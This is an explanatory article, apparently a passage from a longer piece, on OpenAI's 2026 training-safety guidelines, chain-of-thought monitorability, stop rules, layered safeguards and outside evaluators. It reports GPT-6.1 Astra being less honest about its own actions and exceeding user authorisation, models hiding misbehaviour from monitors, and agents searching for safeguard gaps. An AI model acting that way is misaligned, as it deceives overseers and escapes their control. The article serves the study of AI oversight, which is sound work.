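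The guidelines also keep a model's step-by-step reasoning away from the automated graders that set its rewards, because penalising visible reasoning can hide misbehaviour without removing it. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning. Cundy and Gleave similarly recommend keeping a second detector out of training.

Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by an OpenAI group that includes chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, examined two rough indicators: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The group concludes that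 models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

A recent change to the architecture of OpenAI's models could add to the problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the models can now think for longer before producing each piece of visible reasoning, which may make that reasoning less revealing. Three safety researchers had raised concerns about the change before OpenAI fired them. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling information, but the researchers dispute its account.

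Other guidelines cover when a training run must stop. Bu gives the fullest list in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague outside the work looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Monitoring must have high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

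A monitor with high recall for known misbehaviour can still miss unknown kinds, and it can influence training even if it never sets a reward. If developers repeatedly restart a run until the monitor flags nothing, they favour models whose misbehaviour it can't detect. A penalty in every episode would favour such models much more strongly.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Counting attempts reveals a problem sooner because they are more common than successes. Saunders and colleagues similarly learned more about their Pong agent by counting the catastrophes it attempted.

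### Adding safeguards where training falls short

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. The company therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised.

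Extra safeguards can make up for imperfect carry-over if they fail for different reasons. In the database example, training left 730 expected deletions a year. A monitor that blocks 99% of them leaves 7.3. A second, independent safeguard that blocks 99% of the rest leaves 0.073, and a third brings the figure well below the target of 0.01. But if the second safeguard misses the same unusual cases as the first and blocks only half of the remaining deletions, 3.65 are left. Independence is harder to assume when an agent searches for gaps, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

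Safeguards are also expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks that month.

A developer that bears such burdens alone may fall behind its competitors, which is one reason OpenAI wants shared standards. Its latest proposal would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and require companies to show they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), notes that OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits. Anthropic has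 separately delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident.

Outside researchers may soon be able to check some of the claims about training. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
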